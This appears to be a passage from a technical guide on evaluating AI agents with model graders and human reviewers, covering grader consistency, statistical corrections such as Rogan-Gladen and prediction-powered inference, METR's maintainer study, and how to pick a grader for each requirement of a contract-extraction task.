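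*Written reasoning* made Yorke's grader less repeatable. When the instructions asked for reasoning before the verdict, rerunning them changed 17.7% to 21.2% of outcomes, compared with 2.0% to 7.0% when they asked for the verdict alone. A model that writes only a label has fewer chances to diverge between runs. However, the grader declared ties on 43.5% of questions when asked for the verdict alone, compared with 18.5% when asked to reason first, and the study had no human labels to show which verdicts were better.

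The grader in *Rubricon* had several of these advantages. It judged one explicit criterion, returned a single word and was a newer model than those in *Rating Roulette*. No study has varied all these factors in one experiment, so we don't know how much each one contributes.

### Repeatable but wrong

A grader's repeatability is also weak evidence of its accuracy. The grader in *Rubricon* agreed with itself 97.2% of the time, but when Tkachenko and colleagues compared it with experts on more than 3,400 verdicts, kappa was only 0.581. Random variation was therefore not the main reason it disagreed with them.

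Tiwari tested the difference directly in September 2026. GPT-2, a very small model from 2019, answered 100 questions three times each. Nine people scored the 300 responses, and two models running on a local computer scored each response three times with the same rubric.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with human scores | 0.275 | 0.340 |
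| Average distance from human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average bias | +23.0 points | +9.5 points |

Llama repeated its own scores more consistently than the other model but was less accurate. On mathematics, its scores were almost unrelated to the human scores (correlation 0.026). The nine people's scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another, so noise in the human scores can't explain this. The two models' scores also correlated more with each other (0.531) than either model's did with the human scores, so agreement between the models would also have been a misleading sign of accuracy. Both models are small and old by current standards, and a stronger grader would probably do better.

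### Contradictions between comparisons

A grader can give the same verdicts every time, and those verdicts can still contradict each other. If it picks reply A over reply B, B over C, and C over A, no ranking of the three replies fits its verdicts.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measures how unstable a grader's verdict is on a single pair of answers and how far its verdicts on a set of answers depart from a consistent ranking. For a small Qwen3 model, instability was about 0.13 on an easier set of comparisons and 0.38 on a harder one. The score for departures from a consistent ranking rose from about 2 to about 6. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.9 barely changed any of these figures, so random word choice probably causes little of the inconsistency. A larger Qwen3 model was slightly less consistent on both sets.

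### Separating the output from the grader

When a score changes after someone rewords the grader's prompt, the new prompt may be stricter or just less precise. *Item response theory*, a method from educational testing, can separate these effects. On an exam, it uses many students' answers to estimate each student's ability separately from the difficulty of the questions, since both affect the result.

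Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, applied it to model graders. Each output takes the place of a student and has a hidden quality, θ. Each version of the grading prompt takes the place of an exam question. The researchers used four versions: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. For each version, the probability that an output scores at least *k* is

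P(score ≥ *k*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β_*k*))).

The threshold β_*k* is the quality at which an output has an even chance of scoring *k* or more, so a stricter prompt has higher thresholds. The discrimination α determines how sharply the probability rises around the threshold. If the threshold for a score of 4 is 0.5 and an output has a quality of 1.5, its chance of scoring at least 4 is 88% when α is 2, but 62% when α is 0.5. With the lower α, the score depends more on chance and less on the output's quality.

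A program estimates all these values together from the scores. Each output has the same θ under all four prompts, so the method attributes differences between prompts to α and β.

Choi and colleagues then apply two tests. In the first, they group outputs by score, measure how much θ varies within the groups, and compare this spread across the four prompts. The standard deviation of the four spreads should be less than 10% of their mean. In the second, they calculate what share of the variation in estimated θ reflects real differences between outputs rather than uncertainty in the estimates. This share should be above 0.7.

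Seven models graded news summaries on four qualities, and 9 of the 28 combinations of model and quality passed both tests. GPT-4o passed on relevance, factual consistency and fluency but failed on coherence, where the spread varied by 29% between prompts. GPT-4o mini passed on coherence but failed on factual consistency, where the spread varied by 92%. A grader may therefore be sensitive to prompt wording on one criterion but not on another.

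On chat replies, only 2 of 35 combinations passed. Choi and colleagues interpret a low result on the second test as a fundamental limitation of the model, but the scale is probably at least part of the cause. All seven models fell well below 0.7 on whether a reply was understandable, which had only two possible scores, and four yes-or-no verdicts contain little information about an output's exact quality. A prompt could pass the first test even if a typing error made the grader take one point off every output, because the spread within each score could stay the same.

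### What majority voting can fix

The simplest remedy for an inconsistent grader is to run it several times and take the majority verdict. Suppose it gives its usual verdict on a reply 80% of the time, and the votes are independent. With three votes, the majority matches the usual verdict if all three do or exactly two do, which has a probability of

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896.

If a grader gives its usual verdict 80% of the time, the majority of three independent votes will match that verdict 89.6% of the time, and the majority of five will match it 94.2% of the time. Voting therefore makes an error more likely when the usual verdict is wrong.

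Voting worked well in *Rating Roulette* because the graders' usual verdicts were right more often than not. On the summaries, taking the majority of three runs raised balanced accuracy above the single-run average, from 59.1% to 61.4% for Llama, from 69.8% to 72.3% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 79.4% to 80.6% for Qwen3. Turning off random word choice gave 58.4%, 69.3% and 79.2%. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that removing the randomness harms accuracy, but most of the gap between these scores and the majority scores came from voting. The scores without randomness were less than a point below the single-run average, which is no more than the usual variation between runs.

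Yagubyan calculated that it takes an average of 11 votes to match a grader's own 50-vote majority with 95% probability. A single vote matched that majority 86.6% of the time, so three votes would have been enough if the grader were equally consistent on every question. But its disagreement was concentrated on about half of the questions, where even 50 votes were too few. Three were enough for the rest. When a grader gives its usual verdict on a reply only 55% of the time, a majority of 11 votes matches that verdict just 63% of the time. The shop would learn more from recording such a reply as a close call than from collecting more votes.

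### More repeats or more outputs

If the shop only needs the agent's average score, inconsistent verdicts matter less because many of the changes cancel out. Yorke's three runs of the default instructions gave totals of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100, although a fifth of the individual outcomes changed between runs. Between the first two runs, 56 outcomes moved towards one model and 49 towards the other. Small changes in the total can still affect a model's rank when scores are close, and the tested model placed 11th, 7th and 11th of 28.

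Suppose the shop grades *n* outputs *m* times each. If *s_o* is the standard deviation of quality between outputs, and *s_e* is the standard deviation of repeated scores for the same output, the variance of the average is

*s_o*² / *n* + *s_e*² / (*n* × *m*).

Extra gradings reduce only the second term, while extra outputs reduce both. The standard error is the square root of the total. With *s_o* = 0.4 and *s_e* = 0.2, the results are:

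| Outputs | Gradings of each | Total gradings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.045 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 0.092 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 0.041 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 0.020 |

Grading 20 outputs five times each doubles the standard error compared with grading 100 outputs once each. Repeats make more sense when an output costs much more to produce than to grade, as with an agent that works for hours, or when the shop needs a reliable verdict on each output.

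Ayyagari's results fit this formula. With Gemini as the grader, Arena-Hard could not reliably separate six of the nine pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking. Removing the grader's inconsistency from the calculation left the same six unresolved, because the benchmark had too few questions to tell those models apart.

Grading more outputs, or grading each one more times, would not remove a constant bias, such as that of the strict and lenient essay graders or the 23 points by which Tiwari's Llama grader scored too high.

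## Human review and the correction of automated scores

Comparing a grader's scores with human labels reveals a constant bias, and a formula can then remove most of it. But people also make mistakes and apply different standards, which limits how accurate the correction can be.

### Forms of human review

In *expert review*, people with relevant training or responsibility grade the outputs. For the shop, this could be the employee who normally approves refunds. In *crowd review*, many people without special training grade the outputs, usually for pay through a website. They can judge whether a reply is easy to understand, but probably not whether it complies with consumer law.

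In a *spot check*, people read a small sample of outputs that another grader has already scored. A random sample can reveal both false passes and false fails, while a sample of failed outputs can reveal only false fails. In *blind double grading*, two people grade the same output without seeing each other's verdict or the automatic one, and any disagreement is settled by discussion or by a third person. Graders work blind because seeing another verdict can sway them, as may have happened with the TREC assessors who saw GPT-4o's labels.

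*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* disputes Anthropic's description of human graders as the gold standard, noting that people agreed with each other only 66% of the time on one well-known set of comparisons and 63% on MT-Bench. The researchers also gave people the consistency tests they had designed for model graders. On complex tasks, people's verdicts on a pair of answers did not match in a third of cases when the answers were shown in reverse order.

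Human comparisons are also slow. Twenty graduate-level researchers averaged 7.3 minutes per comparison when the answers came from models of very different ability, and 10.4 minutes when they all came from one model. At the slower rate, 200 comparisons take about 35 hours.

These figures come from people choosing between whole answers, often of similar quality. People agree more when the question is narrower. In Peng and colleagues' benchmark, for example, agreement on single rubric items was 90.4%. Human labels are therefore a much better standard for some questions than for others.

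### Mistakes and differences of opinion

Suppose two employees grade a reply that gives the right refund and payment date but doesn't apologise for the broken kettle. If one fails it because they overlooked the date, the other can settle the disagreement by pointing to the date in the reply. If one fails it for the missing apology, pointing to the text won't help, because both have read the reply correctly and the rubric doesn't say whether an apology is required.

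A team can separate the two cases by showing both reviewers the relevant evidence and asking them to grade again. Many of the TREC assessors' errors, for example, were simple oversights. If the reviewers still disagree, their disagreement is probably about the standard itself.

Adding reviewers helps with mistakes, because a majority can outvote one person's slip, but it doesn't settle a difference of opinion. A vote of 51 to 49 produces a firm label that almost half of the reviewers reject. The shop can settle the disagreement by adding a rule about apologies to the rubric. If competent people will always differ, the shop can record the share who would pass the reply and use that as the label. A model grader that gives the same verdict as the minority on such a reply has not clearly made an error.

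### METR's study of code changes

In March 2026 METR published a study of how often software *maintainers* would accept AI-written code that passes SWE-bench Verified's tests. Maintainers decide which changes to merge into a project's main code. METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. Together these projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

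The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five models: three versions of Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5. Of these, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers accepted each change or asked for revisions, and gave a reason. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each change.

METR also slipped in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged months or years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. On average, they judged the 47 changes to be 90% of the way to mergeable, so most of the rejected ones probably had small faults or were rejected over a difference of opinion. Without this comparison, METR would have blamed the models for every rejection.

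The adjustment divides each acceptance rate by the 68% rate for human changes. If maintainers accept a model's changes on 34% of tasks, its adjusted score is 0.34 / 0.68, or 50%. The test results need no adjustment because all the human changes pass the tests. METR reports an average gap between test pass rates and maintainer acceptance rates of 34.9 percentage points before the adjustment and 24.2 after. These gaps imply roughly the following averages.

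| | Pass the tests | Accepted by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Human changes | 100% | 68% |
| AI changes, unadjusted | 58% | 23% |
| AI changes, adjusted | 58% | 33% |

Maintainers therefore accepted about 40% of the AI changes that passed the tests, or nearly 60% after the adjustment. METR summarizes this by saying they would reject roughly half. They rejected some changes for poor style or ignoring the project's conventions, but others because the code broke something else or did not fix the problem.

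The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. With only 47 human changes, the 68% could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points. METR's published standard error of 2.7 points does not include this uncertainty. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human changes, which would make 68% too high and the adjusted gap too large.

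METR counted every change that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject. To check this assumption, it had maintainers review the 31 failed changes, which covered 27 tasks, and found a valid change for only one task. That is far fewer unfair tests than OpenAI's audit suggests, but OpenAI looked at tasks that its model often failed.

Unlike in normal practice, the maintainers couldn't run the projects' automatic checks, and METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models. But each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises the code. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the figures don't describe current agents.

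Two further results are weaker. Acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points, and the difference shrank to 4.1 points when METR included only models that were the best when released. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* also reports the study's estimates of *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes based on test results and 8 minutes based on maintainers' decisions. These estimates required extrapolation because the benchmark's tasks vary little in length.

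### FrontierCode 2.0

Having maintainers read every change is too slow for regular testing. For its FrontierCode benchmark, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has maintainers write down their standards in advance so that programs and language models can apply them. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced the current version in October. More than 20 open-source developers wrote its tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each.

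The grading method combines several kinds of check and comes mostly from the first version, which *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail.

| Requirement | How the benchmark checks it |
|---|---|
| The change works | Run the maintainer's tests on it |
| Existing code still works and follows the style rules | Run the project's own build and checking commands |
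| The agent's own tests are useful | Run them on the old code, where they must fail |
| The change is no larger than necessary | Limit the files and number of lines it may touch |
| The code is well designed and readable | Have a language model compare it with a written criterion |

For open-ended tasks, a language model can first edit the maintainer's tests to fit the function names the agent chose. This addresses the kind of false fail seen in pylint-4551, but a faulty edit could let bad code pass.

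Each criterion is either a *blocker*, which a maintainer would insist on before merging, or a lesser sign of quality. A change that misses any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the total weight of the criteria it meets. For example, if the blockers carry 60% of the weight, a change that meets all of them and half of the rest by weight scores 80%.

One grading error on a blocker can therefore reduce the whole score to zero. If a task has ten blockers and the grader wrongly fails each one 2% of the time, independently, a perfect change scores zero in 18% of trials. Cognition increased the number of blockers by 43% in version 2.0. The same increase would give this task about 14 blockers, and a perfect change would then score zero in 25% of trials.

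Some blockers also reflect one maintainer's opinion. In a task from the first version, the agent had to send all warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the rest directly. The result looked identical to users, but a later change to the function would affect only the first line. The maintainer had made this a blocker, but another maintainer might have merged the change and asked for a correction later.

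Version 2.0 puts more weight on *thoroughness*, meaning requirements that an agent should infer without being told. For example, if the task describes a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a related place, the agent should fix both. Cognition applied similar scrutiny to the projects' own code, and audits often found edge cases that the original changes had overlooked. In 80% of tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged. At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and the next-best model 28.6%.

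A task's author tests its grading by trying to pass with a deliberately lazy solution and by writing a valid solution that differs from the reference. The author also writes four solutions of varying quality to check that the scores separate them. Lu and colleagues report an error rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's, although they say in one place that this figure covers false passes and in another that it covers all misclassifications. They do not report how often maintainers would merge passing changes, which is the comparison METR made.

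### How reviewers change over time

Grading standards can shift during a project. Reviewers get tired and start to skim, and new people join who read the rubric differently. Reviewers also need criteria to grade outputs, but revise those criteria based on what they learn from grading. Shreya Shankar and colleagues named this *criteria drift* in 2024. An employee might start by accepting any polite reply about the kettle, then see several that never say when the money will arrive, and begin failing replies that leave this out.

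The early and late grades then measure different things. Suppose an employee passes 95% of acceptable replies in May and 85% in June, and never passes an unacceptable one. If 60% of the agent's replies are acceptable in both months, the agent's score falls from 57% to 51% even though the agent hasn't changed. A shop that graded the old version in May and an equally good new version in June would wrongly conclude that the new one was worse.

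Drift of this kind probably explains part of METR's finding that maintainers accepted only 68% of previously merged changes. Ordinary disagreement between maintainers also contributes, since someone else may have made the original decision, and the study can't separate the two. METR notes that maintainers' standards could also shift as agents take on more of the writing and reviewing.

The simplest protection is to mix outputs from all versions in random order and hide which version produced each one. Fatigue and changing criteria then affect every version about equally. METR did something similar by including changes from several models in each batch. The shop can also measure drift by giving the same person some old outputs again, unmarked, once they have had time to forget their first verdicts. Before an employee leaves, the replacement should grade some of the same outputs blind.

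If the criteria have changed for a good reason, the team should update the rubric and regrade the earlier outputs. It can also keep a fixed set of outputs with frozen human labels. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses such a set to detect changes in model graders.

### Correcting a score for known error rates

Once the shop has labels it trusts, it can use them to correct the scores of outputs that nobody has read. Let θ be the true success rate and *p* the share of outputs that the grader passes. Let *t* be its *true-pass rate*, the share of correct outputs it passes, and *f* its *false-pass rate*, the share of wrong outputs it passes. Every pass is either a correct output or a wrong one, so

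*p* = θ × *t* + (1 − θ) × *f* = *f* + θ × (*t* − *f*).

Subtracting *f* and dividing by *t* − *f* gives

θ = (*p* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*),

or in words,

true rate = (observed rate − false-pass rate) / (true-pass rate − false-pass rate).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. The shop's grader passes 61% of outputs, including 95% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. The corrected rate is (0.61 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10) = 0.51 / 0.85 = 0.60, which matches the experts' count.

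The grader's errors also shrink every difference in the true rate by the factor *t* − *f*. If the true rate rises from 60% to 70%, the observed rate rises from 61% to 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.85, or 69.5%, so a true gain of 10 points appears as 8.5. With a true-pass rate of 80% and a false-pass rate of 40%, the same gain would appear as 4 points. If the two rates are equal, the verdicts contain no information about correctness and the formula divides by zero.

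METR's adjustment is a special case of this formula. It uses a true-pass rate of 0.68 and a false-pass rate of zero, because it assumes that maintainers never accept a change they should reject. For AI changes that passed the tests, it corrects a 40% acceptance rate to 0.40 / 0.68, or 59%. If maintainers also accepted 5% of bad changes, the corrected rate would be (0.40 − 0.05) / (0.68 − 0.05), or 56%.

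The correction estimates the pass rate the human reviewers would have given, so it includes their errors. If 90% of outputs are correct but reviewers mislabel 5% of all outputs at random, they will pass 86%, and a perfect correction will also give 86%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, avoid this problem by assuming that people never disagree or that a fixed procedure settles their disagreements.

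### The uncertainty this adds

The shop doesn't know its grader's error rates exactly. It estimates them from a sample of *m*₁ correct and *m*₀ wrong outputs that people have labelled. If the grader then scores *n* other outputs, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² × *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + θ² × *t*(1 − *t*)/*m*₁] / (*t* − *f*)².

The first term reflects the choice of outputs, and the other two reflect uncertainty in the error rates. Suppose the shop uses the 100 labelled outputs from the confusion table, 60 correct and 40 wrong, and its grader passes 61% of 10,000 new ones. The 95% margin of error is 6.0 points. It would seem to be only 1.0 point without the correction, but that figure ignores the grader's bias. Grading a million more outputs would only reduce the margin from 6.0 to 5.9 points, because the labelled sample would still be small.

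Lee and colleagues tested the correction in 10,000 simulated evaluations for each of 21 true success rates, using a grader that passed 90% of correct outputs and 30% of incorrect ones. The uncorrected 95% intervals almost never contained the true rate, except at the few values where the two kinds of error nearly cancelled. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

The shop could also ignore the grader and report the success rate among the labelled outputs, which sometimes has a smaller variance than the corrected estimate. Lee and colleagues calculate that if the grader is equally accurate on correct and wrong outputs, it must be right at least 85% of the time for the correction to give the smaller variance. At 90%, the correction does so only for true success rates between about 17% and 83%. On comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on pairs of answers,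 none of the seven model graders they examined was accurate enough. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

If the grader passes most new outputs, most labels should go to correct outputs, because the result depends mainly on the grader's true-pass rate. With the shop's error rates and an observed pass rate of 90%, the best split of 100 labels is about 86 correct and 14 wrong. Achieving this split requires a pool of outputs whose correctness the team already knows or can guess.

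### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* uses the same labels more directly. People label a random sample of the outputs, and the team calculates how much higher the grader scored that sample than they did. It then subtracts this difference from the grader's average on all the other outputs:

estimate = grader's average − average of (grader's score − human score) in the sample.

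In the shop's sample of 100 outputs, the grader passed 61 and people passed 60, so the grader's pass rate was one percentage point higher. The grader passed 61% of the other 10,000, and subtracting that point gives an estimated human pass rate of 60%. The method also works for marks on a scale. If a grader gives 5,000 essays an average of 7.4 out of 10, and its marks average 0.6 higher than human marks on a random 50 of them, the estimated human average for all 5,000 is 6.8.

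Sampling error in the difference depends on how much the grader and the reviewers disagree. They gave different verdicts on only 7 of the 100 outputs, so the difference is fairly precise. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples this method has a smaller variance than Rogan and Gladen's correction.

A refinement called PPI++ gives the grader a weight, λ:

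estimate = human average in the sample + λ × (grader's average on the other outputs − grader's average in the sample).

Setting λ = 1 gives the basic method, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels. The best λ depends on how closely the grader's scores follow the human ones, and for the shop it is about 0.85. The methods give these results for the shop's data.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
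|---|---|---|
| Grader alone, uncorrected | 61% | ±1.0 |
| 100 human labels alone | 60% | ±9.6 |
| Rogan and Gladen's correction | 60% | ±6.0 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 60% | ±5.3 |
| PPI++ | 60% | ±5.1 |

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, expresses the benefit as an *effective sample size*, the number of human labels that would give the same precision without a grader:

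effective sample size = *m* / (1 − ρ² × (1 − *m*/*N*)).

Here *m* is the number of labelled outputs, *N* is the total number of outputs and ρ is the correlation between the grader's scores and the human scores. For the shop, ρ² is about 0.73, so its 100 labels are as informative as about 359 labels used without the grader. In Arawjo's simulations, the grader made the labels about 1.5 times as informative when ρ² was 0.4, and there was almost no gain when ρ² was below 0.2. For pass/fail verdicts, a ρ² of 0.4 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6.

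The sample has to be random. If employees label only the 39 outputs that the grader failed, they will find 3 that are correct and conclude that the grader scores outputs 7.7 points too low. Adding 7.7 points to the uncorrected score of 61% gives 69%, which is much further from the truth. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels for each system or version under test. He also warns against using the same labels to improve the grader's prompt, because the grader would then look more accurate on the sample than it is on other outputs.

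### When error rates differ between systems

Human labels are expensive, so the shop may want to reuse the labels for one agent's outputs to correct another agent's scores. Suppose its next agent succeeds on only 20% of requests and the grader's error rates stay the same. The grader then passes 27% of the outputs. Rogan and Gladen's correction gives (0.27 − 0.10) / 0.85, or the correct 20%. Subtracting the old difference of 0.01 gives 26%, because that difference depended on how many of the first agent's outputs were correct. Lee and colleagues therefore prefer Rogan and Gladen's correction when the labels come from a different set of outputs.

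Their argument requires the error rates to stay the same, and they may not. Suppose two agents both succeed on 60% of requests, and the grader passes 95% of each agent's correct replies. It passes 10% of the first agent's wrong replies but 30% of the second's, because they are more convincing. Overall, it passes 61% of the first agent's outputs and 69% of the second's. Correcting both scores with the first agent's error rates gives 60% and 69.4%. The correction widens a false lead from 8 points to 9.4 because it divides the difference by 0.85 (0.95 − 0.10). With a worse grader, the divisor would be smaller and the lead would widen further.

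In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a severe case of this in real data. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers, and Mistral Large graded them. Measured against the known answers, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen on biology.

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma (points) | 95% interval |
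|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan and Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan and Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The uncorrected scores put the wrong model ahead, and using the same error rates for both models made the mistake much larger. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. Only PPI++ identified the better model, and it overstated the lead so much that its interval missed the true value. The grader was hardly better than guessing on Gemma's answers, with a *t* − *f* of 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's.

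Fiedler recommends reporting *t* − *f* for each system, along with the difference between systems. A large difference is a reason not to use one system's error rates for another, but doing so can be unsafe even when the difference is small. For example, a grader with *t* = 95% and *f* = 10% on one agent and *t* = 90% and *f* = 5% on another has a *t* − *f* of 0.85 on both. If both agents succeed 60% of the time, the grader passes 61% of the first agent's outputs and 56% of the second's. Correcting the second agent's score with the first agent's error rates would give 54% instead of 60%.

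Error rates can also vary between kinds of output from the same system. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore estimates them separately for different groups of outputs. The shop could estimate separate rates for refund and delivery questions, but it would need enough labels for each group.

### Reporting a model-graded result

Teams often check a grader against some human labels, find high agreement, and then analyse its scores as if people had given them. Arawjo simulated this practice with equally good systems and graders with various biases. On rating scales, false differences between systems were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range often described as almost perfect. This is probably because such a grader has little random error, so even a small bias towards one system looks statistically significant. For pass/fail verdicts, higher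 kappa reduced the risk, but in one simulated case with a kappa of 0.81 the analysis still produced a false difference about 37% of the time.

A team that only needs to know whether a system meets a required standard can use the test in *Noisy but Valid* (2026). It estimates the grader's error rates from a small labelled sample and accounts for the uncertainty in those estimates, so the chance of wrongly concluding that the system meets the standard stays below a chosen limit.

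Arawjo's and Fiedler's checklists for reports both include the exact grader model and prompt, how the team chose outputs for labelling, the correction method, and an interval that accounts for the uncertainty from the labels. Arawjo's also includes how often the human reviewers agreed, and Fiedler's includes the grader's error rates on each system. The shop's report might read: "The agent handled 60% of refund requests correctly (95% interval 55% to 65%). A model grader scored 10,000 replies, and we corrected its average with PPI++, using 100 further replies chosen at random. Two employees labelled those replies without seeing the grader's verdicts, and a manager settled their disagreements. The grader passed 95% of the correct replies and 10% of the wrong ones."

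## Choosing and combining graders

Some outputs need only one check, such as whether the agent refunded $40 for the kettle, but many have to meet several requirements of different kinds. Suppose the shop buys its kettles under a 40-page supply contract, and an AI system turns the contract into a 12-field database record and a 200-word summary for the shop's buyers. The fields are the contract number, supplier, customer, signing date, start date, end date, total value, currency, payment period, notice period, governing law and automatic renewal. The shop runs the system on this contract 20 times.

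The record needs a valid format and the right values. The summary should be clear, make only claims the contract supports, and be legally adequate, which here means covering every term the buyers need to know to protect the shop. A program can't tell whether the summary is clear, but it can check the format perfectly, so a lawyer's time is better spent judging legal adequacy than counting fields.

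### The common rule and its premises

Anthropic recommends code checks where possible, model graders where necessary or where flexibility helps, and human graders for additional validation. The preference for code depends on four premises:

1. Someone can state the requirement as a condition that a program can compute.
2. The task tells the system about that condition.
3. The condition holds when the requirement is met, and only then.
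4. The check costs less than the alternatives.

If all four are true, a code check is always right and costs the least. If one is false, the remedy depends on which one.

*Stating the condition.* A program can easily test whether the end date is 31 December 2028, but not whether a summary is clear. Measuring sentence length instead would test a different requirement. Company names fall in between. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models turn long documents into structured records, including credit agreements with 13 fields and an average of 137 pages. Each field has its own test. An agreement number must match exactly, an amount may differ slightly, and a model grader compares borrowers' names, because "ABC Corp" and "ABC Corporation" are the same company.

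Anthropic describes a problem in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. If a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, and the tests check only one location, an agent can fail through no fault of its own. Adding a sentence to the task fixes this without changing the grader. Likewise, the shop has to tell its system which date format to use and how to mark an empty field.

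*Matching the requirement.* A check produces false fails if its condition can be false when the requirement is met. *General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a rule-based checker rejected "4.9 N·m" as the answer to a physics question because the reference answer was 4.9 J, which is the same amount of energy. A rule for converting units would fix that. An example from Anthropic is harder to fix. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the test's author had foreseen. This was a false fail if the requirement was to help the customer, but not if it was to enforce the policy.

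A check produces false passes if its condition can be true when the requirement is not met. For example, a record can have a valid format and still be incorrect. In Ferguson and colleagues' experiments, about 27% of the fields in validly formatted records failed their tests. On sports results, 90% of the outputs had a valid format, but only 12.5% of the fields passed. Strict grading caused part of that gap, because a structural difference could fail a whole list of athletes even when most of the individual values were right.

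A check can be useful even if only its passes or only its failures are reliable. A record that fails a format check is unusable, but one that passes may still be wrong. Exact matching of names is reliable only when the names match. How to combine a check with other graders depends on which of its results is reliable.

A code check costs almost nothing to run, but someone may have to prepare reference answers for it. Ferguson and colleagues' annotators spent 2.9 hours on ten credit agreements, or about 17 minutes each. At that rate, the shop could prepare one reference record and use it to check all 240 field values from its 20 trials. If it instead ran the system once on each of 20 contracts, preparing the reference records would take almost six hours, and a person could probably check the outputs directly in about the same time. A model grader that reads the contract needs no reference record,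 and Dev and colleagues estimate that model graders cost less than a thousandth as much as nonexpert human graders.

### Choosing a grader for each requirement

The shop can apply the rule to one requirement at a time by answering four questions:

1. Does an exact condition exist? If so, use a code check.
2. If not, does a trusted source settle the matter? If so, compare the output with the source.
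3. If not, would two experts reach the same verdict? If so, have them write a rubric for a model grader. If not, clarify the requirement or leave the decision to a named person.
4. What do a false pass and a false fail cost? The answer determines how much extra checking the verdicts need.

Dividing the requirements further is unnecessary, since Dev and colleagues found that splitting a rubric into weighted subcriteria made total scores less accurate.

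A program can check *valid format* exactly. It can read the record, confirm that it has 12 fields of the right types, and count the words in the summary. The check should be as strict as the software that will use the record. In Ferguson and colleagues' experiments, 31 of the 103 unusable outputs had a stray comma before a closing bracket. If the shop's database rejects such records, the check should reject them too, but if the import software removes the comma, the check should also remove it before testing the record.

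*Field values* also have exact conditions once someone has prepared a reference record. Numbers and dates need an exact match after the program standardises their notation. A tolerance would be a mistake here, because the 0.1% error that Ferguson and colleagues' preset allows for amounts is $2,000 on a $2 million contract. The supplier and the governing law also need a model grader, because different wordings, such as "English law" and "the law of England and Wales", can mean the same thing.

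The field check should also distinguish a missing value from an invented one. If the contract gives no end date, the correct entry is an explicit blank. Buyers might act on an invented date but would probably look up a missing one. Ferguson and colleagues separate these errors by recording whether each field has a value, is explicitly empty or is absent from the record.

To find *unsupported claims*, a model grader can compare each claim in the summary with the contract, which is the trusted source. However, a fully supported summary can still leave out something important.

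*Clarity* can't be checked against a source, but experienced buyers would probably agree on most summaries if the rubric were specific. "The summary is clear" is too vague. A better item is "Each sentence about a duty says who must do what and by when, and the summary explains any legal term that a buyer may not know." A model grader can apply this item after the shop has compared the grader's verdicts with those of two buyers.

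*Legal adequacy* is the hardest to automate, because two lawyers may disagree about which terms a short summary needs. They could settle some of this in advance by listing required terms, such as the notice period and automatic renewal. A model grader could then check for those terms, and a lawyer would judge whether the wording is misleading.

| Requirement | What settles it | Grader | Worse error |
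|---|---|---|---|
| Valid format | Exact condition | Code check | Neither, because both are easy to notice |
| Field values | Reference record | Code check, then a model grader for mismatched names and governing law | False pass |
| Unsupported claims | The contract | Model grader with the contract | False pass |
| Clarity | Agreement among buyers | Model grader with a rubric | Neither |
| Legal adequacy | Professional judgement | Lawyer | False pass |

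When one kind of error costs more than the other, the most accurate grader may not be the best choice. Suppose 10% of summaries contain an unsupported claim. Passing one of these summaries costs the shop $500 on average, and failing a sound one costs $5 because someone has to reread it.

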